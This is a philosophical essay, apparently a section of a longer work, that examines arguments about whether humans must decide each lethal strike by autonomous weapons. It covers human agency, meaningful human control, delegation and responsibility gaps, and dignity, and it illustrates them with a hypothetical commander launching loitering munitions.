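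The argument can be made without the third premise, though. Even if software never decides anything, an out-of-the-loop munition still kills at a moment when no human can decide against it. Someone who thinks that people must keep the power to decide against a killing can object to this alone. The best arguments for a human presence in lethal decisions are mostly attempts to explain why that power matters.

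### The Red Cross on intent

The ICRC explains this view by arguing that a human intention should lie behind each attack. It met independent experts, including Leveringhaus, for two days in August 2017 and set out its conclusions in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018). The report starts from the Martens Clause, which dates to the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907. Under this clause, civilians and combatants remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause is a binding test for new weapons or only an ethical guide. The ICRC used it to ask whether people may leave life-and-death decisions to machines even if the machines comply with every existing rule.

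The ICRC's argument depends on what the user of a weapon knows. A person who fires an ordinary weapon chooses a specific vehicle to attack at a specific place and time. A person who activates an autonomous weapon supplies only a technical description of a target (a "signature"), an area and a period, without knowing which vehicle will match. In the ICRC's view, it can therefore be argued that she does not apply her intent to each specific attack.

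The ICRC thought that letting a weapon select its target weakens the user's moral responsibility, because responsibility involves giving reasons as well as identifying causes. After a strike, anyone can explain that the munition hit a tank because the tank matched the target signature. It is harder to justify hitting that tank in those circumstances if nobody considered them. The ICRC compared this to laying landmines. The soldiers who lay them know where the mines are, but not who will step on one or when, and have in effect removed themselves from the decision about each victim.

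The commander can fairly justify every strike by saying that these were enemy tanks and she had to stop them from getting across. Her reason is general, but soldiers in battle often have no better reason for shooting at one enemy rather than another. But she cannot claim that anyone checked whether some feature of a particular case outweighed the general reason. The argument from intent therefore depends heavily on how often such features occur and how much it matters that someone notices them.

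It also depends on how close the connection between intent and attack has to be, which the ICRC left open. Some people whose views it described want human intent applied to every decision to kill. The ICRC asked for less. It said it is not enough that a human developed, deployed and activated the weapon, and it wanted a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between the user's intent and the consequences of a specific attack. In a companion article for its law and policy blog, the ICRC added that this does not necessarily rule out autonomy in weapons but does require limits. A ten-minute flight leaves much less time for something unexpected to happen than two days of circling. The commander's two hours over twenty-five square kilometres fall somewhere in between, and the argument does not establish when she loses the connection.

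On 12 May 2021 the ICRC took a stricter position on autonomous weapons aimed at people and recommended that states rule out their use, partly on ethical grounds. It objected that sensors and software were "in effect" replacing human decisions about life and death. By saying "in effect", the ICRC could object to the absence of a human decision without claiming that the machine makes one. In March 2026 it was still appealing to humanity and public conscience, and it cited the ban on anti-personnel mines as a precedent.

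Opinion polls may offer some evidence of the public conscience, though the ICRC warned that public opinion is not the same thing. In a 2017 Ipsos poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries, which the ICRC cited, 56 per cent opposed autonomous weapons and 24 per cent supported them. An earlier survey found 81 per cent against autonomous weapons but only 53 per cent against remotely controlled drones, which suggests that respondents objected to the autonomy as well as to the use of robots. One of their main reasons was that humans should always make life-or-death decisions. Others were doubts about the technology, which engineers might one day resolve.

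### The power to hold fire

Leveringhaus gives a more specific account of what a human adds in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2016). He accepts that autonomous weapons are best seen as carrying out decisions their programmers have made, but he argues that it is bad for them to replace human agency with artificial agency. He calls this the Argument from Human Agency. By artificial agency he means only that a machine interacts with its surroundings and changes them. Human agency, on his account, includes the ability to refuse an order, and soldiers have often declined to engage the enemy when ordered to. An autonomous weapon will carry out its programming once it has found a target, so removing humans from the point at which it strikes makes it impossible to revise a decision to kill.

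Suppose one of the commander's munitions finds a tank whose crew have climbed out and are eating lunch beside it. The tank is a lawful target and so are the men. A human gunner with the same view could fire, or she could wait ten minutes for the men to leave and then destroy an empty tank. She might hold fire because she pities them, or because the scene makes her doubt that they are still fighting. The munition dives as soon as the image matches its stored description. An engineer could add a rule about crews outside their vehicles, but only if someone had thought of the case beforehand.

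Leveringhaus does not claim that the men have a right to this mercy. In the theory of just war he works with, combatants have no moral claim that the enemy not attack them. He argues that morality involves more than rights, and that killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible. This makes his argument easier to accept than one on which the munition violates the crew's dignity, since he does not have to show that it wrongs them. But a benefit that nobody is owed can be given up in exchange for others. Leveringhaus concedes that if autonomous weapons saved many lives, that gain might outweigh the loss of human agency. He concludes that the argument makes using them harder to justify and puts the burden of proof on their defenders, but does not show that using them is always wrong.

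One objection is that an ordinary cruise missile also cannot respond to changes at the target, even though it may fly a long way and the people there may have changed by the time it hits. The ICRC replied that such a missile is still meant to hit a specific target at a specific time, and that a person can deactivate some missiles after launch. Leveringhaus similarly argues that NATO's bomber pilots over Kosovo, who flew at 15,000 feet and never saw their targets, still had to decide whether to push the button.

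The pilot and the commander each made the last human choice before an attack, but only the pilot's choice concerned a particular target. He could spare the bridge because a train was due. The commander could spare tanks in general by cancelling the mission, but she could not choose to spare the crew at lunch because she did not know about them at launch. This is a real difference, because mercy is usually a response to particular people in particular situations.

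Some established weapons also leave their operators unable to spare a particular person. An artillery officer who shells a map square for an hour does not know who is in it. Leveringhaus accepts that, on his argument, many established weapons are more troubling than people commonly assume. That is consistent, but it is awkward for campaigners who want to say that autonomous weapons cross a line that armies have so far respected. Autonomous munitions that attack only tanks might leave more people alive than an hour of shelling.

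Leveringhaus's argument also supports a weaker requirement than its supporters sometimes want. A working veto would satisfy it, because an operator who can see the crew on her screen and has time to call the munition off can still revise the decision, even if no human approved the strike. Leveringhaus adds that an operator's real chance to override such a weapon may be vanishingly small, in which case the veto is worth little. But his reasoning doesn't justify requiring human approval of each strike where a veto would be enough.

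### Orders, conscripts and atrocities

Soldiers are less free than most people to act on their own judgment. Armies train them to fire on command and punish them if they refuse lawful orders, and a conscript may never have wanted to serve. Leveringhaus himself repeats the just war theorist Michael Walzer's description of combatants as the human instruments of the state. If soldiers are already instruments, replacing them with machines may seem to lose very little.

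But a soldier can refuse to kill even without permission to refuse. A frightened conscript can aim high, or report that he saw nobody, and his officers often cannot prove otherwise. So the freedom an army officially allows a soldier is a poor measure of what a human adds to the decision.

A different objection is that a conscript's own autonomy counts in favour of the machine. The state forces him to risk his life and to kill people he has no quarrel with, and an autonomous weapon would spare him both. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) draws on the philosopher Bradley Strawser's earlier argument for remotely piloted drones. Strawser argues that a state fighting a just war is justified in using weapons that move its soldiers out of danger, just as earlier armies were justified in adopting spears, guns and tanks.

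The ICRC has a good reply to the argument that autonomous weapons reduce the risk to soldiers. Remotely controlled drones also keep soldiers away from danger, so protecting them does not justify letting a weapon pick its own targets, except perhaps where people cannot react in time, as in defence against incoming missiles. But a drone pilot still has to kill, so the reply does not address the moral burden. Requiring a human in every lethal decision means that some human must carry that burden, and in a conscript army it may be a nineteen-year-old who had no choice. Supporters of the requirement can at most offer him a guarantee that he may refuse, which armies do not usually give for lawful orders.

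The most serious difficulty for the argument from refusal is that a person who is free to spare people is also free to massacre them. Staff Sergeant Robert Bales of the US Army left his base in Afghanistan without authorisation and murdered civilians in a shooting rampage, which a loitering munition would not do of its own accord. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2009 that human soldiers commit war crimes with frightening frequency, and concluded that an autonomous weapon need only perform better than the average soldier. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* restates his case.

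This objection is strong against anyone who thinks human agency is good however it is used. A defender can reply more narrowly that machines would prevent atrocities like that of Bales, who acted against his orders, but would make massacres that governments order easier. A government that orders a massacre needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse, delay or talk to journalists. A government with obedient machines would not need these people, so a conscript's refusal to shoot prisoners would no longer protect them.

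Which of the two effects matters more depends on the army. In a disciplined force under a lawful government, unauthorised crimes may be the greater danger, and machines might reduce them. Under a murderous government, losing soldiers who can refuse orders could be much worse. This is a reason to care about the power to refuse across a whole army, even if few soldiers use it and some use it unwisely. But the argument rests on consequences, and a critic could fairly say that it no longer appeals to respect for autonomy.

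Leveringhaus gives three further replies to the point that humans are unreliable. First, autonomous weapons will not be like-for-like replacements for soldiers, so most opportunities for human wrongdoing will remain. Second, he doubted in 2022 that near-future machines would perform better than people. Third, a fully armed weapon system can do far more damage than one soldier. His doubt about performance could become out of date, but the other two replies do not depend on it.

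### Judgement without rules

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering could never remove and that would not apply equally to driverless cars, and in 2015 they published two. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) lays out the one about moral judgement: an autonomous weapon could exercise moral judgement only if someone could reduce moral judgement to a complete list of rules, and nobody can do this, so an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

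They mainly argue that moral judgement cannot be fully codified. They cite John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that applying any code of conduct mechanically, however subtle the code, will sometimes strike people as wrong. They also cite Jonathan Dancy, who holds that moral judgement always responds to the details of a particular case and does not work by general principles at all. The crew eating lunch is such a case, because a rule to spare crews who have left their vehicles would also spare a crew who had jumped out to repair a track and would be firing again in five minutes.

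The weaker premise is that a machine needs codified rules. Philosophical Disquisitions objected at the time that machine learning lets a system infer principles from large sets of examples, so no programmer has to write them down. That objection is stronger in 2026 than it was in 2015, because the leading AI systems now get most of their abilities this way. The difficulty of writing the rules down is therefore no longer a good reason to think that no machine could exercise moral judgement, though this does not prove that any machine does.

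But a weapon that learns is harder to predict, which is a problem for its defenders. The ICRC warned that people have only a limited ability to understand how a learning system turns inputs into outputs, and that earlier tests become meaningless if the system continues to learn in use. A munition with a short list of rules will attack the crew at lunch. One that has learned something like discretion might spare them, but the commander who launches it would be less able to predict what it will do. Making the machine's judgement more like a human's may therefore weaken the link between what it does and what the commander intends.

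Another reply, which *A case for “killer robots”* attributes to Burri (2018), is that such weapons need not be capable of sophisticated moral deliberation, provided that humans use their own moral reasoning to limit how the weapons are used. The commander has done this by limiting the weapon to tanks, a small area and a short time. The reply works well for a warship far out at sea but less well on land, because some of the judgements depend on the facts at the time of the attack, such as whether a farmer's family is sheltering beside one of the tanks.

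Purves and his colleagues also considered whether a machine without judgement might still do better overall. It could make fewer mistakes of fact and execution, even if it made moral ones. Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates this with invented figures. A soldier with sound moral judgement is slow and picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5 per cent of the time. In a hundred attacks the machine would hit fifteen fewer wrong targets, and it seems perverse to prefer the soldier for his good intentions.

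### Acting for the right reasons

Some who hold that only a human may decide to kill argue that results are not all that matters, because just war theory also requires those who fight to act for the right reasons. The tradition goes back to Augustine and Thomas Aquinas, who cared about a soldier's will as well as his actions. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins later summarised the objection in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. Acting for a reason takes mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. On this view, a weapon has no such mental states, so it cannot kill for the right reasons.

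Purves, Jenkins and Strawser supported this view by comparing the machine to a sociopathic soldier, who obeys the rules of war but cannot be moved by the moral reasons behind them. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to kill, even if he never broke a rule. Any army will include some sociopaths, since recruiters cannot screen them all out. But the three philosophers saw an important difference between accepting that and adopting a policy of fighting wars with large numbers of sociopaths. They thought a policy of using autonomous weapons was roughly like the latter.

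The comparison is effective, but some of the unease may come from a suspicion that the sociopath will stop obeying the rules. Skerker and colleagues also concede that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for cruel or racist ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would be a reason to welcome the machines. Ordinary soldiers probably have mixed motives, such as fear, loyalty and a wish to get home. If each killing must come from a proper appreciation of moral reasons, much lawful killing by humans also fails that requirement.

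Nobody objects to rifles for lacking reasons, because the reasons that count belong to the person holding the rifle. Likewise, if an autonomous munition is the commander's tool, it is enough that she acts for the right reasons. The objection that the munition has no reasons therefore works only if it stands between her and the killing as something like an agent of its own, which Robillard denies. Leveringhaus's argument is stronger here because he can grant that the munition merely executes her decision and still object that nobody can revise it.

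Purves, Jenkins and Strawser held that there is always a serious moral reason against using autonomous weapons, but that other considerations could outweigh it, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. Like Leveringhaus, they therefore support a presumption against these weapons rather than an absolute prohibition, though for different reasons. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins later argued that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to opponents who can understand the value of a life. They based this argument on volunteers and left aside the harder case of conscripts, a large omission because conscripts fight in many wars.

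### All autonomous weapons, or only those used against people

None of these arguments applies to every autonomous weapon. If nobody is likely to die, there is no decision to kill for a human to make or revise. A gun that shoots down incoming rockets and a munition that hits an unattended radar both fit the definition of an autonomous weapon. The argument from human agency gives no reason to object to them as long as they are used away from bystanders.

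It is harder to say what counts as using a weapon against people. The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons that apply force directly to persons, as opposed to objects. The commander's tanks would count as objects, although each successful strike will probably kill the three or four people inside. Leveringhaus also treats a weapon programmed to find tanks as one that does not deliberately target individuals. His reason is practical. A machine can recognise a tank much more reliably than it can tell a combatant from a civilian, so he expects armies to build weapons for such targets.

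That is a good reason for treating tanks differently under the law, but it has nothing to do with mercy or the power to refuse. The crew at lunch would benefit from a gunner's second thoughts as much as a platoon on foot would. The ICRC has partly acknowledged this. Its 2020 report with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which it quoted in the notes to its 2021 position, says that ethical concerns could also arise over "inhabited military targets", such as aircraft, vehicles and buildings.

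Anyone who accepts the argument from human agency should therefore apply the presumption whenever people are likely to die, whether the sensor is meant to detect bodies or vehicles. The presumption would then cover crewed tanks, warships and aircraft, and the commander would need a strong reason to send the munitions without a working veto. She might have one if the only alternative were to shell the whole square.

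## The view that lethal tasks may be delegated if humans keep command

Some writers on military AI hold that people can delegate lethal tasks to machines much as commanders delegate them to soldiers, as long as a human sets the terms, can end the arrangement and answers for the result. A colonel who orders an attack on a ridge does not choose which enemy soldier each rifleman shoots at, and nobody thinks she has given up command by leaving that choice to them. On this view, respect for human autonomy depends on how people delegate and does not require a human to choose each target.

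### Deciding whether to decide

The rule behind this view comes from Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*. They compared six sets of AI principles, including the Asilomar principles and the *Montréal Declaration*. They noted that when people adopt AI, they willingly give up some of their power to decide, and concluded that people should keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves. People may give up a decision when an overriding reason, such as efficacy, outweighs the loss of control, but they must be able to take it back. Floridi and Cowls call this "meta-autonomy" and give the example of a pilot who can turn off the automatic pilot and regain full control of the aircraft. They add that people need to know how an AI would act in their place to decide whether it should make a decision for them.

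An earlier version of the rule was more cautious. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) wrote that the central point was to protect the intrinsic value of human choice, "at least for significant decisions". They also wanted the public to have a say on which tasks people should not delegate to AI. The 2019 passage on autonomy leaves out the phrase about significant decisions. One of the six documents, by a House of Lords committee, was stricter still. It said in 2018 that nobody should ever give AI "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". Floridi and Cowls cite this as a narrow version of the principle of autonomy, but their own rule would let someone give a machine that power for a good enough reason, as long as that person could take it back.

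The commander with the ten loitering munitions passes most of this test easily. She still sets the class of target, the area and the time limit, and leaves to the munitions the identification of each tank, the strike and part of the legal judgement. She delegates these for efficacy, because ten munitions can search the whole square at once and her operator could not study ten video feeds. If she has watched tests of the munitions in similar terrain, she also knows roughly how they will act in her place.

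How far a human commander can take back a delegated decision depends on the stage of the attack and on the radio link, which the enemy may jam.

| Stage | Radio link working | Radio link jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | She can cancel the mission | She can cancel the mission |
| Circling | The operator can recall any munition | Nobody can recall a munition; it searches until the two hours are up |
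| Diving at a tank | The operator has a few seconds, if the design allows an abort | Nobody can intervene |
| After a strike | The operator can recall the other munitions but not undo the strike | Nobody can do either |

Nobody can undo a strike, but the rule requires only that people can take back the task. A pilot who turns off the autopilot does not undo the miles it has flown either, but most of what an autopilot does needs no undoing. Recalling a weapon protects only the people its munitions have not yet hit, and the first sign that something is wrong may be a strike on the wrong vehicle. A human gunner cannot call back a shell either, but she chose its target. The power of recall was supposed to make up for the commander not making that choice.

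Jamming is a more serious problem. Floridi and Cowls ask that a delegation remain overridable "in principle". If a recall button that fails under jamming is enough, the rule restricts almost nothing. If the recall has to work in the conditions the commander expects, the rule conflicts with one of the main reasons for wanting these weapons, which is that they keep working when the enemy has cut the link. A commander who delegated for the sake of that efficacy could not take the decision back once the link was cut. Any weapon that met the Dutch definition in Taddeo and Blanchard's collection would automatically fail this stricter reading.

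Engineers could avoid this by building munitions that break off and crash harmlessly when they lose contact. That would satisfy the stricter reading, but the enemy could then stop all ten with one jammer, and few armies would buy them. The two-hour limit is a weaker substitute. It guarantees that the delegation will end at a time the commander chose, but nobody can reconsider before then.

### Tracking and tracing

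It might be a mistake to rely so heavily on a human's chance to intervene. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed an account of control that does not require a human to intervene, or even to be watching, when the weapon strikes. They adapted it from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. An agoraphobic who cannot go out to help someone in the street fails the first condition, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second.

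The theory is compatibilist, meaning it holds that people can be responsible for what they do even if all their actions have ordinary causes. A compatibilist need not think that responsibility vanishes whenever a machine takes over a decision. Someone might suspect that it does if they believe, in the tradition of Kant, that responsibility depends on a special human power to escape such causes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people act, and apply versions of the same two conditions to the whole process.

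Their first condition is tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They take the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A munition that correctly hits a tank meets the condition only if it would have left the object alone had it been something else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by looking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. A munition that recognised tanks by their caterpillar tracks might likewise hit every tank in the square and then a bulldozer, and its earlier successes would not have shown that it was under control.

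The munition must also respond to the commander's reasons. She wants to stop the tanks from crossing. If a crew has surrendered, that reason no longer applies to their tank, and a munition that attacks it anyway has failed to track her reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with critics that the robots of 2018 would fail in this way if they started attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment. But they pointed out that people can also meet the condition by simplifying the environment. A driverless car that cannot handle cyclists may be under control on a road that has none. Similarly, the commander can choose an empty stretch of desert or cut the two hours to ten minutes. Whether the same munition is under meaningful human control could therefore depend on where and for how long she uses it.

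The account is less clear about whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons belong to some human along the chain, who may be a designer or a legislator. They accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack still has meaningful control of it, since it does what she wants, and that she is plainly culpable. This has an odd result in the case of the crew eating lunch beside their tank. A callous commander would be in full control of the munition that kills them, while one who would have waited for them to leave would not, although both launched the same weapon with the same orders. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can fairly reply that control is necessary for acting well but not sufficient. However, a weapon can then pass their test without being acceptable.

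*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) makes the criticism that the relevant reasons, once weighed, may not favour any single action. The crew at lunch could be such a case. Pity is a reason to wait and the danger that the tank will drive off is a reason to strike, and a thoughtful gunner might find that neither outweighs the other. She would still have to make the choice herself. A munition would instead follow a default that an engineer may have picked for other purposes, and the tracking condition leaves unclear whether following that default counts as responding to human reasons.

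The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame her for its effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver is in no state to drive responsibly when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. Similarly, the commander may be responsible for a strike, even if she could not influence it at the time, because she was responsible when she launched the munitions.

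The same person must meet both parts of the condition. Suppose the engineers know that the munitions sometimes mistake tractors for tanks in low light, but assume that armies will take account of this. The commander accepts that she will answer for the strikes, but nobody has told her about these mistakes, and she overestimates the munitions. Everyone has behaved fairly normally, yet nobody satisfies the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this pattern a responsibility gap.

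Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a middle position in an older dispute. Some critics, such as Peter Asaro, hold that a human must make a decision close to the time of each attack. Mark Roorda argues that existing NATO targeting procedures are enough if commanders follow them properly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require a human near the strike in space or time, but they doubt that procedures alone can secure it. They cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to assess before using such weapons, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether her staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A general may be unable to assess all this even if a rule makes her responsible for it, so tracing depends largely on training.

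### Orders fixed in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a way for commanders to exercise control before an attack. It is meant for cases in which people cannot usefully intervene because a system acts too fast, many systems act at once, or a system does so little for so long that nobody can keep paying attention. A commander would write an "advance control directive" for her weapons, modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients say what treatment they would accept if they became unable to decide.

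She would first work through possible missions in simulation with engineers, lawyers and other experts, slowly enough for people to think. The directive would then set out the system's capabilities and weaknesses, the conditions in which it may operate, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also say who is responsible for which parts of the system's behaviour and what records the system must keep. For the ten munitions, it could specify what happens if the link fails or people are standing next to a tank. The crew at lunch might well come up during planning, and somebody would then have to decide about them.

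Devitt borrows a standard from medicine for judging whether a directive is valid, and it requires more than a signature. A patient's consent carries little weight if doctors misled her or told her too little. Likewise, a commander whose staff gave her selected facts to suit some agenda has not really made the decision herself, and Devitt thinks the commander then cannot be morally responsible for it. Devitt argues that any justified use of autonomous weapons should have a directive, not that any particular use is justified. Her less controversial examples are robots that search tunnels for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and defences against cyberattacks.

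The medical precedent is discouraging, though. Devitt cites extensive evidence that advance care directives have failed to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and discussing every possible change is very hard. She replies that autonomous systems, unlike people, can be limited to a few functions and will not change their minds about the agreement. But the difficulty in hospitals was mainly one of foresight, and a munition that follows its directive perfectly will still follow it in a situation that nobody foresaw.

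### Responsibility that no one can hand over

A group in Canberra has turned the view that humans keep command into rules. E-International Relations' *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems) takes no position on whether states should have such weapons. Its main claim is that responsibility for their effects "cannot be delegated to technology". Because machines are not moral or legal agents and cannot make ethical choices, the group considers it a mistake even to speak of delegating responsibility to them. Responsibility stays with humans, above all those who use the weapons, and extends through the chain of command.

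The group therefore advises that the greater the risk to civilians, the higher the rank of the officer who must authorise the mission, and the more immediate her authorisation must be. The weapon may work on its own only while its effects remain reasonably foreseeable. Two hours might be acceptable for munitions over open desert but far too long near a village. The group also accepts autonomy as a way to achieve an outcome "when other forms of control are denied", which seems to allow the jammed munitions that posed a problem for Floridi and Cowls's rule.

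An event may be nobody's fault, so even if we agree that a machine cannot be responsible, it does not follow that some human always is. The Canberra group in effect concedes this, since it holds people responsible for intended effects and for foreseeable unintended ones, which leaves out effects that nobody could have foreseen.

The main objection to delegating lethal tasks is based on those unforeseeable effects. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that with autonomous weapons there may be no such person. The programmers may have warned of the weapon's limits, and a learning system can do things they did not program. It seems unfair to blame the commander for a choice she could neither predict nor control, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Robillard explains in his Oxford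 Uehiro Centre post that philosophers who rely on this responsibility gap mean it as an objection in principle, unlike worries about proliferation or abuse by states.

The size of the responsibility gap depends on how unpredictable the weapon is. Suppose tests have shown that one munition in two hundred will attack a tractor. If the commander knows this and launches them over farmland, she knowingly risks the farmers' lives and is clearly to blame if any are killed. An artillery officer who knows that some of his shells fall short is in the same position. A gap appears only if the munition does something that no reasonable testing would have revealed.

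Even then, a defender of these weapons can say that ordinary weapons also cause blameless accidents. If a shell with a hidden flaw lands on a farmhouse, nobody concludes that artillery is wrong in principle. The best reply is that the shell has malfunctioned, whereas an autonomous munition may have worked exactly as designed, but in conditions that were new to it. This is likely to happen more often as armies leave more choices to learning software. So there is a real gap, but it concerns weapons that learn or that meet unfamiliar surroundings much more than autonomous weapons as such.

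### Accepting responsibility for the unpredictable

In 2022, Taddeo and Blanchard tried to close the gap with what they call a "moral gambit", a proposal Chomanski (2023) examines in *A Moral Bind?*. The people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon know that it may do things they cannot predict. If they go ahead, they accept moral responsibility in advance for those things too, and hope that nothing goes wrong. They must do this voluntarily and as individuals. Taddeo and Blanchard reject the simpler solution of holding whoever occupies a certain office responsible, because it makes people responsible only in name and produces scapegoats. They want armies to support the people who take the gambit by providing systems whose workings humans can interpret, good technical knowledge, audits, and procedures for correcting mistakes.

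Agreeing to take the blame may not by itself make a person blameworthy. A mother who offers to go to prison for her son does not become guilty of his crime. But a person who takes the gambit also sets the events in motion. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She cannot predict the result, but she chose to rely on the coin, so she cannot blame it afterwards.

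Kozlovski distinguishes being accountable, which means being a proper target of blame or praise, from being answerable, which means being able to explain and justify what happened. A commander who has taken the gambit is accountable for the tractor driver's death but may not be fully answerable for it. She can explain to his family why she launched the munitions, but perhaps not why one of them targeted him.

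Taddeo and Blanchard themselves allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons. They argue that with lethal weapons a person would gamble with other people's lives, and that her willingness to take the blame does not make this permissible. Civilians are immune from attack, so nobody may risk their lives on an unpredictable choice of target. Combatants may have given up their right not to be killed, but only on the understanding that the enemy will kill them intentionally rather than through a gamble that fails.

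The line between lethal and non-lethal weapons is hard to apply to the commander's munitions. Taddeo and Blanchard classify a weapon by the purpose of its use, and say that one used to destroy equipment may count as non-lethal. Her purpose is to destroy tanks, but it would be perverse to call an attack non-lethal when it will probably kill their crews. If the attack is lethal, she cannot take the gambit, and an unattended radar is about the most she could attack on Taddeo and Blanchard's terms. Their argument may also rule out shelling a map square, because an officer who does that is also gambling with the lives of whoever is in it. To avoid this, they have to show that uncertainty about what a weapon will select is morally worse than uncertainty about whom a shell will hit.

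Chomanski raises a more practical difficulty. He accepts the restriction to non-lethal weapons for the sake of argument, but thinks that probably nothing would happen to Jay, a senior military official who takes the gambit and loses. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody. Chomanski also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report, which found that American military justice depended on soldiers reporting themselves and on commanders who had little reason to pursue a case.

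This is good evidence that accepting responsibility may have few consequences inside an army. It is weaker evidence against autonomous weapons, because people chose the target in Kabul and still escaped punishment. If armies rarely hold anyone to account even when humans decide, keeping humans in the decision does not guarantee accountability. Reform could create a new problem. If Jay really faced prison for an outcome he could not predict, an informed officer in his place might sensibly refuse the gambit, and the weapon would not be used.

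### Who may delegate a choice about someone else's life

Even if the commander understands the munitions, has planned carefully, can recall them and is ready to answer for what they do, the choice she hands over concerns other people's lives. Following their medical model, Floridi and colleagues asked whether people are the patient or the doctor in relation to AI, and answered that they could be either, depending on the circumstances. In the square, the commander resembles the doctor, while the tank crews and the farmers are patients who have not consented.

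Advance control directives have the same weakness, because a commander signs for other people's bodies and not, as a patient does, for her own. Devitt acknowledges that commanders may face no physical danger, but replies that they risk legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong. These risks may make a commander more careful, but they do not give her authority over anyone's life.

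Since no crew consents to a human gunner's fire either, the commander's authority to have the tanks destroyed must come from somewhere else, presumably from her state and the law of war. If so, she can delegate only as much authority as she was given. A farmer with a permit to drain a field may hire anybody with a digger, but a patient who has agreed to an operation by a particular surgeon has not agreed to let a student perform it, however skilful. Supporters of delegation liken the permission to kill in war to the farmer's permit, while those who think only a human may decide to kill liken it to the patient's consent. The rule of deciding whether to decide cannot settle this disagreement, because it applies only to choices that people are already entitled to delegate.

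Floridi and colleagues suggest involving the public in deciding what not to delegate. This would give the commander's fellow citizens a say, but not the tank crew or the farmer, who are likely to live in another country. Treaties come closer to including them, because governments on both sides of a future war can agree on what their commanders may leave to machines. But a government may not represent the views of its conscripts or farmers, and rebel groups do not usually negotiate treaties.

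## The view that the person targeted is wronged

A commander can delegate only the authority she has, and some lawyers think that nobody has the authority to kill without applying their mind to the decision. *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (Heyns, 2017) takes this argument from the philosopher Peter Asaro. Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer, had warned the UN about autonomous weapons in 2013 as its special rapporteur on unlawful killings. If the argument is right, a commander who lets software choose whom to kill wrongs the victim, even if the law of war allowed her to kill him and no soldier would have chosen better. This wrong is separate from any effect that delegation has on the commander's own agency.

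### Dignity and autonomy

AI guidelines tend to group autonomy with dignity, as Kant did, and the European expert group's 2018 draft derived autonomy from dignity. But autonomy concerns a person's power over her own life, while dignity is her standing as more than an object, so she can lose most of her autonomy without losing any dignity. For example, the law of war lets captors decide when a prisoner of war eats, sleeps and exercises, but forbids them to parade her before a jeering crowd.

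An argument based only on the target's autonomy would count against nearly every weapon. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, reports an objection of this kind by Ariadna Pop. If dignity is the worth people have because they are autonomous, then an autonomous weapon violates it by interfering with their choices, but so does any other force that harms them. Pop also considers the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's idea that modern societies give everyone the rank they once reserved for nobles. Being killed by a lesser entity might insult that rank, though Pop points out that campaigners against these weapons do not argue this.

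Campaigners argue that the way someone becomes a target can itself be degrading. The ICRC says it matters "not just if a person is killed or injured but how", and the "how" includes the process of deciding. It adds that autonomous weapons remind some people of the extermination of vermin.

### A judgement about this person

Heyns argues that autonomous weapons should not pick targets even if they can do so properly, and he expects them to get steadily better at it. Human rights law forbids arbitrary killing, and in his view a killing is arbitrary unless a human has deliberated and concluded that force is necessary in that particular case. An enemy soldier may have lost her protection from attack, but she keeps her other rights, including a right to be taken seriously as a separate and irreplaceable individual. Software that attacks whatever fits a description treats everyone who fits it the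 same.

He supports this with two cases from outside the battlefield. Human rights bodies object to mandatory death sentences because a legislature has decided in advance, and in the abstract, that everyone who meets certain criteria must die. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because it violated the passengers' dignity. The commander with the ten loitering munitions also decides in advance about people she knows only as members of a category.

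Both cases show that deciding by category can wrong people, but the people in these cases had unusually strong claims. A court owes a defendant a judgement on what she herself did, and the passengers had done nothing. The law of war, as Heyns accepts, lets commanders target people for their status as enemy fighters without checking whether each one is a threat. His comparisons therefore apply better to the farmer next to the tank than to its crew.

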